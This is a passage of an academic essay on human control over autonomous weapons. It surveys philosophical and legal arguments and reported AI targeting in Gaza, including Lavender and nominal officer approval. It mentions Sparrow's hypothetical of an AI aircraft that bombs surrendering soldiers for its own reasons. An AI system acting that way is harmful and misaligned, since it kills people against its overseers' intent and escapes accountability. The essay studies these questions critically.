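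Russia's position shows why the phrase "human control" is so widely accepted. In September its delegate called human control an important element in ensuring that these weapons comply with the law, but wanted each state to choose its own forms and methods. A state could then call almost any arrangement human control. Article 36 made the same complaint about the British promise in 2013.

### Sparrow's argument about responsibility

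The philosophical case for control owes much to Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007). Sparrow imagines an aircraft, directed by an advanced artificial intelligence, that bombs enemy soldiers who have clearly shown that they want to surrender. The machine has not malfunctioned. It has its own reasons, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much. If a human pilot did this, a court could try the pilot for a war crime. In outline, Sparrow argues as follows:

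1. A war can be fought justly only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. The programmers are not responsible if they warned that the machine might choose badly, or if it made choices that they could not have predicted.
3. The commanding officer is not responsible, because the order did not determine what the machine would do.
4. The machine is not responsible, because it cannot suffer and so nobody can punish it.
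5. Nobody else is a plausible candidate, so using such a weapon is wrong.

Sparrow compares the weapon to a child soldier, who acts too independently for an officer to control but is not mature enough to bear full responsibility. The responsibility gap arises when both conditions hold.

The step about the officer is the easiest to dispute. An officer who releases an unpredictable weapon near people risks their lives, and the law already punishes some kinds of recklessness. Sparrow could answer that recklessness is a lesser wrong than a massacre, and that an officer whose superiors had approved the weapon after years of good results may not have been reckless.

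Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016), borrow from engineering the idea of a tolerance level, the rate of failure that people may reasonably accept in a product. If a sound bridge collapses in an unforeseeable storm, there may be nobody to blame, and it was still right to build it. Using a weapon that met a strict enough standard might likewise be right, even if nobody was to blame for some of its failures. The comparison is less convincing from the victims' side, because surrendering soldiers killed by the weapon gain nothing from it, unlike people who use a bridge.

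Sparrow's argument works best against a machine with something like the strong autonomy that Wheeler describes, which few people think current weapons have. For ordinary unpredictable machines, it supports the more modest conclusion that someone has to be in a position to answer for the weapon before it is launched, because an investigation afterwards may find only people who each did their own job properly. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) goes further and makes meaningful human control a condition of any meaningful accountability. The drafters wrote that responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines". That rules out blaming the weapon, but a rule that some officer is always responsible does not make it fair to blame her.

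### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapted a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On that theory, people are responsible for an action when the process behind it is their own and responds to reasons. A person can meet this standard without controlling every muscle, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven thought that people could likewise control a machine without steering it.

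A captain might send a drone over an enemy coast for two hours. The drone listens for air-defence radar signals and attacks any radar it finds by diving onto it, without first requesting human approval.

To track human reasons, the drone must also respond to the facts that bear on them. Suppose the enemy has put a radar on the roof of a hospital. The captain would call off the attack because of the patients. The drone detects only the radar signal, so the patients make no difference to its behaviour. It fails the tracking condition, even though the captain chose the mission and the drone worked as designed. A radio link that let her approve each strike might solve the problem. The navy could also send the drone only over open sea, where no hospital could be near a target. Limiting where a simple machine goes can therefore sometimes meet the condition without a cleverer machine or a person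 watching.

Anyone involved in the drone's design or use may be the person the tracing condition requires. Suppose the drone sometimes mistakes a fishing boat's navigation radar for a military one. The engineers know this, but they expected the army to use it inland. The captain knows that fishing boats fill the bay, but her superiors told her that the drone hits only air defences. If the drone sinks a boat, the engineers and the captain together knew enough to prevent the deaths, but no one person did. To meet the condition, the navy would have to tell the captain about the fault, train her to judge when it matters and give her the authority to refuse the mission.

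The two conditions support Wiener's doubt about off switches. They also explain why a person who approves every strike may lack control. If that person does not understand the drone's weaknesses, their approval does not satisfy the tracing condition.

The tracking condition leaves open whose reasons count. A commander under fire and a government lawyer may weigh the destruction of a radar against the lives of three fishermen differently, and one drone cannot follow both. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require the weapon to respond to the relevant *moral* reasons, so one that perfectly obeyed a murderous commander would not meet their standard. But someone must decide which reasons are relevant before an engineer can build the weapon, and the philosophers' conditions do not specify who.

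### How much control for which weapon

Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini turn the idea into something closer to a rule. In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (2021), they argue that no single amount of control suits every weapon. They use a scale that goes back to the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

| Level | Who selects the target | How the attack starts |
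|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person | A person starts it |
| 2 | A person, from a program's suggestions | A person starts it |
| 3 | A program | A person must approve it |
| 4 | A program | It goes ahead unless a person vetoes it within a limited time |
| 5 | A program | It goes ahead without a person |

The right level of human control depends on the weapon, its mission and its surroundings, but Amoroso and Tamburrini want people to fill three roles in every case. First, a person must be able to prevent a malfunction from becoming an unlawful attack. Second, someone must be in a position to bear criminal responsibility. Third, a moral agent, not a machine, must make the decisions that affect people's lives, bodies and property. The third role is meant to address the argument that killing by machine violates human dignity, which the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller disputes by examining how human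 soldiers actually behave.

Because nobody can be sure how an autonomous weapon will behave in battle, the most demanding levels of human control apply by default. States may use a lower level of control only for exceptions listed in an international agreement. The Phalanx gun would be a natural candidate for an exception, since a sailor has no time to study each incoming missile. The imagined drone operates at level 5, so its owner could not use it unless other states had accepted that kind of weapon as an exception.

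This is the control view in its most usable form, because a navy can use it to decide what to do when unsure. It would also be hard to negotiate, because the member states would have to agree on a list of exceptions weapon by weapon, and they have not yet agreed whether to have binding rules at all. Another weakness is that the scale counts steps without measuring the quality of the judgment at each one. A soldier at level 3 who has a few seconds for each approval may exercise less judgment than a soldier at level 4 who has ten minutes to use a veto.

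### Objections to the demand for control

In *Human-Machine Autonomies* (2016), Jutta Weber and Lucy Suchman object to the usual framing of the question. They extend Hayles's history of cybernetics and the self-governing individual to robots that learn from their surroundings. Weber and Suchman argue that designers kept part of the old picture of the individual when they set out to build machines that would be autonomous individuals. They find the same thinking in the US Defense Department's 2013–2038 plan for unmanned systems.

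Their alternative is to treat autonomy as a product of an arrangement of people and machines. A drone that flies "by itself" depends on analysts, maintenance crews, satellites, maps and a category of people that someone has decided to call hostile. Asking whether the drone or its operator is autonomous ignores most of what makes a strike possible. On this account, a person's degree of freedom to act depends on how the whole arrangement is built.

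Weber and Suchman want to strengthen the case against automating weapons, not to reject the demand for human control. They accept that human and machine agency are inseparable in modern warfare, but insist that law and ethics must still specify what humans are responsible for. A defender of control can agree with nearly all of this. The rolling text already covers testing, training, interfaces and the chain of command, and the tracing condition requires a responsible person somewhere in the design or use of a weapon. The objection does succeed against the view that one operator with a button amounts to control.

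Jens Hälterlein and Weber apply the same thinking to the principles others have proposed for human control. The difficulty is clearest with Article 36's request for accurate information. The captain of the imagined drone learns about the coast from sensors and software, perhaps made by the company that built the drone. If that software labels a fishing boat as military, her information and the drone's mistake come from the same source, so she cannot check one against the other, however much authority she has.

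The best reply is that this is a reason to set a higher standard for human control. The navy could give her an independent source, such as a patrol that has seen the bay, and could forbid launches when she has none. These measures would help with factual errors, such as the one about the fishing boat. They would help less if the patrol had learned the same doctrine, which treats any boat out after dark as hostile. Her sources would then agree because they all classify boats the same way, and a defender of control needs some way to question that classification.

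In *Locating LAWS* (2021), the international relations scholar John Williams argues that the debate over human control assumes a Western and modern idea of the human and presents it as universal. The rolling text has the same problem. It requires the people in charge of a weapon to show "due regard for ethical considerations", but the drafters did not say whose ethics they meant, and the societies that build autonomous weapons are often not the ones where people will die from them.

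A defender might point out that Brazil, Mexico and Panama were among the states that proposed negotiations, and that South Africa wanted them too. The demand is therefore not merely a Western project, though diplomats from anywhere can use inherited concepts without examining them. A better reply, which also answers Hayles, is that the demand does not depend on a sovereign self, only on a person who can understand a weapon, stop it and explain herself to the people she has harmed. But this reply gives the people exposed to the weapon a claim to help decide what counts as a good explanation, and the draft treaty contains no procedure for hearing them.

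The philosopher Nathan Gabriel Wood makes the opposite objection, arguing that a weapon can be permissible even if nobody oversees it while it operates. Navies have long used torpedoes that find a ship by its sound after the crew that fired them has lost contact. If the crew knows that only warships are in the area, a live video link seems to add little. A link can even make matters worse if the enemy can jam it or send false commands through it.

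Supporters of the control view should concede this, and the more careful ones already have. A well-chosen area can meet the tracking condition, and under the December text a weapon that disables itself could be enough without a remote switch. The disagreement is about how long the crew's knowledge stays reliable. It may still be reliable ten minutes after a launch, but not after two weeks, when a ferry could have entered the area. Limits on time and place should therefore be tighter when a person is less able to intervene.

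A proposal from 2026 would replace control with command. A general gives a platoon a mission and limits, relies on its training and answers for how she used it, rather than controlling it as a driver controls a car. The idea is attractive because armies know how to organise command, and because it suits a machine that acts faster than anyone can supervise.

But command works partly because soldiers are themselves responsible. A commander can be punished for failing to prevent or punish her troops' crimes, and the troops can be tried for committing them. Soldiers can also refuse an unlawful order or report it. A weapon cannot be tried, and it does not refuse or report orders. If it bombs surrendering soldiers, the commander has no subordinate to discipline, and we still face Sparrow's question of who is responsible. Command describes well what an officer owes before a launch, but it cannot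 replace the demand that she be able to predict and limit what the weapon will do.

### Weapons that target people

Some proposals in the same talks concern what a machine is allowed to recognise more than how much it decides. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC regretted that the draft contained no ban on autonomous weapons that target people. It proposed one that would cover any autonomous weapon triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, or whose "target profile" represents a person. Edwards reports that Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, also called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, whether by design or in practice.

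A *target profile* is the set of conditions under which a weapon with sensors applies force. An anti-personnel mine has a simple one: enough pressure on a plate. A missile's might be a certain shape and heat, and a learning system might classify any shape that scores above a threshold as a soldier. Article 36's *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024) adopts a description on which the user of such a weapon "does not choose, or even know, the specific target(s)". The user chooses a type of thing, and the weapon hits whatever matches it. Article 36 sees this characteristic as the source of the legal and ethical problems.

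The ICRC wanted to limit autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. A tank remains a military object wherever it is, but a civilian bus is a lawful target only while it carries soldiers, and a sensor may not detect the difference. People are even harder to classify, because a soldier may lawfully be attacked only until he is wounded or surrenders, and he may surrender with a gesture. The ICRC found it difficult to imagine a realistic battle in which an autonomous weapon could be used against people without a significant risk of unlawful killing. It also feared that police forces would adopt such weapons and that armed groups would acquire them.

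All of these reasons fit the control view. If no target profile can reliably detect surrender, a weapon aimed at people will keep failing the tracking condition, and a ban is simpler than a case-by-case test. A competent soldier who had to approve each shot could notice raised hands, so on the ICRC's grounds the wrong would largely disappear if such a person had full power to decide.

Campaigners also demand human control because of what they call *digital dehumanisation*, the reduction of people to data that others then use to make harmful decisions about them. Stop Killer Robots explains the term on its website as how technology "reduces human value and why human control must stay central". The campaign combines the concern about dehumanisation with the demand for control, but the two do not always lead to the same policy. Suppose a border gun marks young men who walk at night as hostile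 because most of the fighters in its training data were young men who walked at night. Requiring a guard to approve each shot may prevent some deaths, but the system would still treat the young men as suspects and show them to the guard already labelled as hostile.

The drafters gave this concern little space. Under the December text, states should prevent and mitigate unintended bias as far as possible, including bias in data sets. That would help if the gun mistook farmers for fighters more often in one ethnic group than in another. It does not address the objection that no set of measurements should make someone a target. That objection would remain even if the gun's error rates were equal for everyone.

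The definition of an autonomous weapon limits the treaty further. In July 2024 the rolling text included a sentence extending the definition to weapons that need only "nominal human input" after activation, which Article 36 welcomed as protection against loopholes. By December 2025 the definition no longer contained that sentence. Even if the ICRC's ban were added to the December 2025 text, a government could let software such as Israel's Lavender or the Pentagon's Maven pick out people or places to attack, as long as someone approved each strike.

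## The human soldier as the standard for judging autonomous weapons

Supporters of human control often rely on what a person would notice, such as an enemy soldier raising his hands. In *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller (2023) doubts that real soldiers notice such things reliably. He argues that critics compare the machine with an ideal soldier who sees accurately, reasons calmly, keeps fear and anger out of his decisions and does what he decides to do. Psychological research suggests that no such soldier exists, and Heller expects machines eventually to obey the laws of war better than people. The *Harvard National Security Journal*, which published the article, added two replies and a rejoinder in May 2025.

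### Heller's argument

The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The laws of war mostly require soldiers to respond to visible signs, such as a uniform, a weapon or raised hands. They seldom require soldiers to know what someone intends.
2. Machines can learn to recognise visible signs, and they will get better at it.
3. Soldiers in combat often misread these signs, and training does little to help.
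4. Machines will therefore come to comply with the law better than soldiers do, at least in some kinds of combat.
5. A state may use an autonomous weapon wherever it complies at least as well as soldiers would.

A soldier who secretly wants to give up remains a lawful target until he shows it, for instance by waving a white flag. Once he does, his enemies must spare him even if they suspect a trick. Heller concludes that recognising surrender mainly requires recognising objects and gestures. He adds that the law requires "constant care" to spare civilians, so a state that could save civilians by sending a machine would have to send it.

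Human Rights Watch imagined a frightened mother running after her two children, who are playing with toy guns near a soldier. Heller concedes that if the guns look real, a person is better placed than a machine to understand that the children are playing. But he then makes the scene more realistic. The soldier is a new recruit who has not slept for 36 hours and recently saw a friend die, and the children are fifteen-year-old boys. This soldier can understand what is happening but may well shoot anyway.

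### The evidence on soldiers' errors

Heller supports the claim about soldiers with a long review of psychological research. These are some of the results he reports:

| Condition | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme lack of sleep | Norwegian military cadets | 59% were willing to obey an order to shoot at people they could not positively identify as combatants |
| High anxiety | Experienced infantry | Shooting accuracy fell by 20 to 40% |
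| High anxiety | Police officers | They shot almost one in five surrendering suspects |
| Holding a gun instead of a ball | Students | They more often mistook objects in other people's hands for guns |
| Misleading information that arrived early | Operators of Patriot air defences | They made more errors than when the same information arrived late |
| Simulated combat | 2,000 US soldiers | A quarter could not hit 23 of 40 targets, the lowest qualifying score |

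Stereotypes also distort decisions. Joshua Correll and his colleagues briefly showed participants images of Black and white men holding guns or harmless objects. Participants mistakenly shot Black men more often than white men, although they could tell a gun from a phone equally well in both cases. In effect, they needed less certainty to shoot a Black man, as a classifier would if its threshold were set lower for one group.

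Similar errors have killed people in war. In 1988 the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Its captain already believed the plane was hostile, and the crew ignored the ship's combat system, which showed the plane climbing rather than descending. In 2021 an American drone strike on a car in Afghanistan killed ten civilians, seven of them children, because the military expected a suicide attack from a car of the same make and model. Heller cites one estimate that misidentification caused 70 percent of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq, and another that it caused 50 percent of those in Afghanistan.

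Experience seems to do little to reduce bias. In a naval simulation, trained air-defence officers showed the same biases as novices. The US Army has looked for ways to correct such biases, but most of these methods replace quick intuition with slow analysis, which soldiers under fire have no time for.

This evidence is strong enough to discredit the picture of a soldier in a firefight as a careful judge. It is weaker as a comparison with machines, because none of the experiments in the table gave a machine the same task. Some of the errors also come from fear of death, so they might support letting a person decide from a safe distance. Heller replies that remote supervisors trust the machine too much or too little, and that their attention drifts when they have nothing to do.

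He therefore wants people to do their thinking before the battle, when they are rested, unhurried and not under fire. He takes up a proposal by the engineer M. L. Cummings for *meaningful human certification*, in which people choose a lawful type of target and check that the weapon can attack it at least as well as soldiers could. People would still exercise a kind of control, but they would do so earlier.

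But people can still choose a bad target category when they have time to think. The strike in Afghanistan began with an expectation about a type of car. If someone had certified a weapon to attack that type of car in that place, the weapon could have killed the same ten people, even though it would not have felt fatigue or fear. A careful certifier should reject such a crude profile, but the officers who ordered the strike also believed they had good grounds.

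### Death by machine as an affront to dignity

Some critics would object to autonomous weapons even if Heller's prediction came true. Christof Heyns, a former United Nations special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, held that using a machine to kill someone wrongs that person even if fewer people die overall. In the passages Heller quotes, Heyns calls the machine "bloodless and without morality or mortality" and says it cannot do justice to the gravity of the decision. He thinks a human being should decide afresh each time, because otherwise the victim becomes "an object eligible for mechanized targeting", with nobody to ask for mercy.

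Heller replies that most modern killing is already like this. A bomber crew at 25,000 feet does not see the people below as individuals. In a "signature strike", a drone operator attacks unidentified men because their behaviour fits a pattern. Someone about to die from an artillery shell cannot tell whether a person or a program fired it. Some victims might prefer a machine, because it does not hate their religion and is not withholding mercy it could have shown.

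The comparison with bombers shows that Heyns's argument applies to more than autonomous weapons, but not that it is wrong. Someone who accepts the argument can say that signature strikes are also an affront to dignity, and many people did object to them. Signature strikes also help to separate two complaints that Heyns makes together. The first is that no person decides, which is a complaint about control. The second is that the victim dies for matching a pattern, which remains true when a drone operator makes the decision. A rule that a person must approve every attack would resolve only the first complaint.

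Heyns himself wrote in a 2013 report to the United Nations that if machines could comply with the law better than people, there might be an obligation to use them. The philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser, whom Heller cites, object that autonomous weapons cannot act for the right reasons. They accept that this objection might not be decisive if such weapons cut civilian deaths in a conflict from 10,000 to 1,000. The dignity argument is most plausible as a serious reason against using autonomous weapons, but one that saving enough lives could outweigh.

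Heller treats the uncompromising version as an article of faith, which one either accepts or rejects. But his own view that outcomes should decide the question is also a moral premise, and no experiment could confirm it.

### The replies and the rejoinder

In one of the replies, Schwarz and Renic, a political theorist and an ethicist of war, deny that critics believe in an ideal soldier. They know of no critic whose case depends on soldiers being even mostly good. They argue that the laws of war are flawed rules for flawed people, and that these laws assume an agent who can understand what it means to kill. In their view, a machine does not meet that assumption because it has no conception of the value of life, however well it classifies targets.

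Both sides are partly right about the critics. Heller quotes Robert Sparrow praising the human capacity to read other people's intentions as "tremendously sophisticated and powerful", and the psychological studies undermine that kind of confidence. But Sparrow's argument about responsibility does not depend on an ideal soldier, and someone can think soldiers are bad at reading intentions and still believe that only a person should take a life.

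Schwarz and Renic's stronger criticism concerns Heller's evidence about machines. To show that machines recognise objects as well as people do, Heller cited a system that sorts photographs of consumer goods with 94.78 percent accuracy, a figure that came from company material. His evidence that machines can recognise weapons with nearly 95 percent certainty came from a promotional video for a product meant for shopping malls and hotels. He was therefore using manufacturers' claims about their machines in a comparison with soldiers at their worst.

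In his rejoinder, *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller accepts that people should distrust such claims. In 2023 he had written that it was "only a matter of time" before machines outperformed soldiers. He now calls this a prediction that may prove wrong, and says that machines might surpass soldiers soon in the air and at sea but perhaps never in dense cities. *Beyond the Ban*, by Trabucco and Heller, had already compared the ability of soldiers and machines to comply with the law. Heller recommends assessing what each can do now, comparing them in a specific kind of combat, and forecasting how each will improve. A state that wants to use the weapon must show that it passes this test.

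This is a fairer test than the one in the original article. Heller adds that machines can train without food or sleep, and that their designers do not have to recreate the fear of death. Schwarz and Renic worry about situations that the training left out, since a slight difference between the training data and the battlefield can cause a learning system to make errors. Heller answers that nobody can prepare soldiers for everything either. That is true, but soldiers differ, and one may hesitate where another shoots, whereas a thousand drones with the same software are likely to make the same mistake.

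In 2023 Heller thought machine common sense was probably decades away, and Schwarz and Renic described AI as useful mainly for narrow, clearly defined tasks. Both views underestimate the AI systems of late 2026. Progress since then makes Heller's forecast about autonomous weapons more plausible, though it does not show that a small drone can recognise a surrender through smoke.

### People as faulty machines

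Heller had accused his opponents of treating weapons as if they were persons. Schwarz and Renic answer that he "unduly technologizes the human". One example they give is his discussion of whether soldiers can unlearn their biases, where he writes that training in statistical reasoning has worked for simple tasks, but that researchers have not fully tested it in complex environments with unfamiliar rules. They remark that a reader might wonder whether the passage is about a person or a robot. They also think he narrows the law to what a machine can do when he describes recognizing surrender as little more than object recognition.

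Heller replies that he was only reporting the work of cognitive psychologists, and that anyone who dislikes it is objecting to the discipline. He also says that the law had a "machine logic" long before he wrote about it. The law divides people into combatants and civilians, or into those who are fighting and those who are surrendering, mostly by what a soldier can see. Such rules are simple enough for frightened people to obey.

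His defence works for the findings. A researcher who reports that exhausted cadets would shoot the wrong people is not treating them as robots, any more than a doctor who tests a driver's reflexes is. The defence is weaker for Heller's idea of success. In the experiments, a soldier's success depends only on shooting the armed man and sparing the unarmed one.

A story that Heller takes from the philosopher Michael Walzer shows what such a score omits. At Anzio in the Second World War, British soldiers saw a German soldier who had forgotten he was exposed and was enjoying the spring weather. They debated whether to shoot him, then scared him away instead. Their sergeant complained that the man would now tell his friends where the trenches were. Walzer admires the soldiers, while Heller sides with the sergeant because the German might have gone on to kill. The law allowed either choice, so both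 would get the same score for compliance.

The idea of the human changes here. A competent soldier becomes one who sorts people correctly and quickly, and mercy towards a lawful target becomes irrelevant or a risk. Heller concludes that in rational decision-making "the non-human is clearly superior to the human". Surgeons face a similar standard when software compares their instrument paths with those of their peers.

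This is a limited instance of what the redefinition view describes, because it shows how a legal scholar reasons, not how armies have begun to train or promote people. The standard also predates learning machines. Psychologists had long compared human judgment with logic and probability, and armies have always tested marksmanship. The prospect of replacing soldiers makes these older measures more important, because a machine might be more accurate than a soldier.

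The German-born philosopher Günther Anders described a feeling that may lie behind such comparisons. In *Die Antiquiertheit des Menschen* (roughly, "The Obsolescence of the Human", 1956), he called it *Promethean shame*, the inferiority people feel toward the things they have made, because the things are exact and replaceable while people are merely born. Anders wrote about visiting an exhibition of new machines with a friend, who lowered his eyes and hid his hands behind his back, as if ashamed to bring such clumsy tools among the machines.

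People can feel ashamed of their limits when they compare themselves with machines, as when hands look clumsy next to a machine built for a single task. Heller's list of the machine's advantages partly reflects this shame, since it consists largely of human weaknesses that machines lack, such as fatigue, anger and sensitivity to noise. But these weaknesses also matter because they can endanger others. A civilian at a checkpoint has good reason to fear a soldier who has not slept for two days, whatever she thinks of machines.

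### Better compliance and fewer deaths

Even if only outcomes matter, better compliance does not necessarily mean fewer deaths. Suppose soldiers carry out 100 attacks and hit the wrong target in 10 of them, while machines make it possible to carry out 1,000 attacks and hit the wrong target in 40. The machines comply better, with an error rate of 4 percent rather than 10 percent, but they hit four times as many wrong targets.

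Heller recognises a version of this problem and thinks the most persuasive objection to autonomous weapons is that they will make war easier to start. Voters in democracies turn against wars that kill many of their own soldiers or many foreign civilians, so a weapon that reduces both kinds of death weakens two reasons for peace. He replies that every precise or long-range weapon has had this effect, and that it would be wrong to expose soldiers to danger merely to discourage their leaders. That is a good reply to someone who wants to ban only autonomous weapons, but the extra wars would be no less deadly.

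In the rejoinder, Heller claims one advantage over his critics because events could prove him wrong. If machines can never comply better than soldiers, he says, he will happily join the campaign against them. But an undated prediction that something will happen "one day" is hard to refute. A state's claim that a particular weapon will outperform its soldiers at sea next year would be easier to check, and his case-by-case test rightly requires claims of that kind.

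The evidence about soldiers weakens one defence of human control, the claim that people make better decisions about whom to attack. Other defences do not depend on people deciding better. People may want someone who can call off an attack when the situation changes, or who can explain to a family why their relative died. Heller argues that autonomous weapons leave no larger gap in blame than soldiers do, because a soldier who makes an honest mistake usually commits no crime either.

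In *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025), the symposium's other commentator, the legal scholar Marta Bo, agrees that the law already leaves many civilian deaths unpunished, but sees no reason to treat this as inevitable. She quotes the legal scholar Oona Hathaway and the journalist Azmat Khan on how it happens. After a bad strike, the person who estimated the casualties can blame pressure from the commander, the commander can blame the intelligence, and everyone can believe the fault lies elsewhere. Learning systems add programmers and data labellers to this chain.

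### Human and machine errors together

Heller rejects the idealised human, as Hayles does, but he is not a posthumanist. For him, an autonomous weapon is a tool that carries out the intentions of the people who program and activate it, and people remain distinct from their tools and responsible for how they use them. He also keeps the old ideal of an agent who perceives accurately and reasons without disruptive emotion, though he no longer expects people to live up to it. Schwarz and Renic make this point by applying his description of the ideal soldier to the machine he imagines.

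Bo is closer to the posthumanists, because she thinks it makes little sense to compare soldiers and machines as rivals. Most armies plan to use them together, which distributes agency and control between them. People choose and label the data from which a system learns, and the system's output influences what other people decide. An error can pass through several of these steps before anyone dies. The *Vincennes* disaster is an older example of a joint failure. The ship's combat system had the plane's altitude right, but the captain's expectation, the pressure on the crew and a display that they disregarded all contributed.

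Heller accepts that such teams need study, but he points to Ukraine as evidence that some states will use autonomous weapons to replace soldiers directly. In such teams, he would keep people in the loop only when the machine cannot be trusted. To apply this rule, an officer would have to know how often the machine is wrong and how often her staff would be. Bo observes that states have not agreed on how much machine error to tolerate, and that statistics on human targeting errors are lacking.

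## AI-generated target lists that people approve

Soon after the war in Gaza began in October 2023, the Israeli army reportedly settled on its own tolerable error rate. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call, described a program that rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to be militants. An officer approved each target before the air force bombed it, so the army kept a human in the loop. Six Israeli intelligence officers with first-hand experience of such systems told Abraham what that approval involved.

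### What the officers described

By their account, Lavender worked much like the insurer's program that flagged Ben. The army trained it on data about known members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It then used mass surveillance of most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents to rate nearly everyone from 1 to 100. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, gives examples of features for such a machine, including sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often.

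In earlier wars, the army could kill someone at home only after an officer had manually cross-checked evidence that the person was a senior member of Hamas's armed wing, found his address and established when he was there. This was manageable for a few dozen commanders. After the Hamas attack of 7 October, the army decided that every member of the armed wing could be targeted this way. It had not routinely tracked the junior members, so it used Lavender to find them.

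| Figure | What it refers to | Who or what it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 37,000 | People marked as suspected militants when the list was at its longest | Four of the officers |
| About 20 seconds | Time an officer spent on each junior target | A senior officer, "B." |
| 10% | Share of marked people who did not belong to the armed wing | The army's check of several hundred names |
| 15 or 20 | Civilians the army would accept killing along with one junior target | Two of the officers |

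About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked the sample of several hundred names and found that 90 percent were affiliated with Hamas. The army then let officers rely on the list without looking at the intelligence behind it. For a junior target, they only had to confirm he was a man, since the armed wings have no women. They could usually tell from a voice. B., who did dozens of these checks a day, said he had contributed nothing "apart from being a stamp of approval".

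Checking a target's sex could not catch what B. thought was the most common mistake. A member of Hamas might give his phone to his son, his brother or a stranger, and the army would then bomb the new owner at home with his family.

B. also said the length of the list kept changing because his superiors demanded more targets. On days when too few people had a high enough rating, the army lowered the threshold for attack. The figure of 37,000 depended, he said, on "where you set the bar of what a Hamas operative is", so it is not a count of Hamas's fighters or of strikes. When the army lowered the bar, police officers and civil defence workers appeared on the list.

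### The army's denial

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) said in a statement to the Guardian that it does not use artificial intelligence to identify terrorist operatives or to predict whether someone is one. It called the system "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and said it was not a list of people whom the army may attack. It also said that analysts must examine each target independently, and that the army assesses expected civilian harm for each target rather than by category.

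*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that outsiders cannot fully test the reported claims unless the IDF gives them access to its systems, but concludes that the IDF used AI more for speed than for accuracy. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the IDF used in Gaza relied on faulty data and rough approximations.

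The army's denial is least convincing on whether it had a program that predicts who is a militant. Abraham obtained footage of a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University in which the head of Unit 8200's AI centre described software that does this, whatever the army calls it. He said it finds "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants and that the army had used it in May 2021. His team ranked the results and chose a threshold.

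We cannot tell from the lecture how carefully officers checked the results in 2023, and the speaker stressed that people make the decisions. The army's directives may well require an independent examination. Abraham's sources say that in practice the army authorised officers to skip it for junior targets, and only the army's records could prove them right or wrong.

### How a threshold changes a list

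Suppose an army uses a program to score 500,000 people, of whom 20,000 are fighters. With a strict threshold, the program flags 90 percent of the fighters and 1 percent of the other 480,000 people. If the army lowers the threshold, the program flags 95 percent of the fighters and 4 percent of everyone else.

| Invented example | Strict threshold | Looser threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Fighters flagged | 18,000 | 19,000 |
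| Other people flagged | 4,800 | 19,200 |
| Length of the list | 22,800 | 38,200 |
| Share of the list who are fighters | 79% | 50% |
| Time to approve the list at 20 seconds each | 127 hours | 212 hours |

When the army loosens the threshold, it finds 1,000 more fighters but also marks 14,400 more non-fighters. An error rate of 1 percent makes even the strict list wrong about one person in five, because non-fighters outnumber fighters by 24 to 1. Ten officers working eight hours a day could approve the entire looser list in less than three days. Checking each person's sex would remove the women but would not help the officers tell which men were fighters.

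The reported 10 percent is the share of wrong names on a list, and it holds only for the threshold at which the army drew its sample. In the invented example, a sample of the strict list would show that 79 percent were fighters. If the army then lowered the threshold, that figure would be far too high for the new list. If the Israeli army did attack at lower thresholds on slow days, as B. said, its error rate on those days was probably higher than 10 percent.

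### Nominal control or a new kind of militant

A defender of human control would say that B. had control in name only, because he could not see why the program had picked a man and had no time to find out. The arrangement fails the tracking condition, because the fact that a phone was second-hand should have stopped a strike but made no difference. It does little better on tracing, since B. knew that about one name in ten was wrong but not which ones. B.'s role was close to the button-pressing that Roff and Moyes wanted to rule out.

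On the redefinition view, the important step came before B. saw a name. A man counted as a militant because his data resembled that of known militants, and how closely it had to match depended on how many targets the army wanted that day. Someone who had worked with the team that trained Lavender told Abraham that the training data included employees of Hamas's Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants. He objected that the team used "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers. The program would look for other people who communicated like them, which made civilians more likely to end up on the list.

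The two readings explain different deaths. An officer with an hour for each name and access to the intelligence could probably have saved the man who had his brother's old phone. But if that officer accepted the definition the trainers used, he would still have approved a strike on a civil defence worker.

Neither reading explains the killing of families well. According to the officers, the army preferred to attack junior members at home because they were easier to find there. Software called "Where's Daddy?" alerted an officer when a marked man entered his house, and the army used unguided bombs because it did not want to waste expensive ones. People made all these choices deliberately. One officer added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. He had a great deal of control over the machine, and he later thought this was a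 serious decision for someone at his level to make.

The army changed its definition of a target before it turned to software. It decided that every rank qualified, and only then needed a machine to produce the names. This counts against a simple version of the redefinition view, in which the algorithm itself changes the definition. A more careful version is still defensible, because the army could not have applied its new definition to tens of thousands of people without the software. The threshold was also easy to move, which then let the army widen the definition again without announcing it.

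### SKYNET and Maven

The US National Security Agency (NSA) had tried something similar years earlier. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked and The Intercept published in 2015 describe SKYNET, a programme that searched phone records from Pakistan for al-Qaeda couriers. It analysed people's travel, contacts and habits such as swapping SIM cards. It gave a high score to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, who had interviewed Osama bin Laden. Reporters who cover militants travel and make calls much as couriers do. A slide listed Zaidan as a member of al-Qaeda, which he denied.

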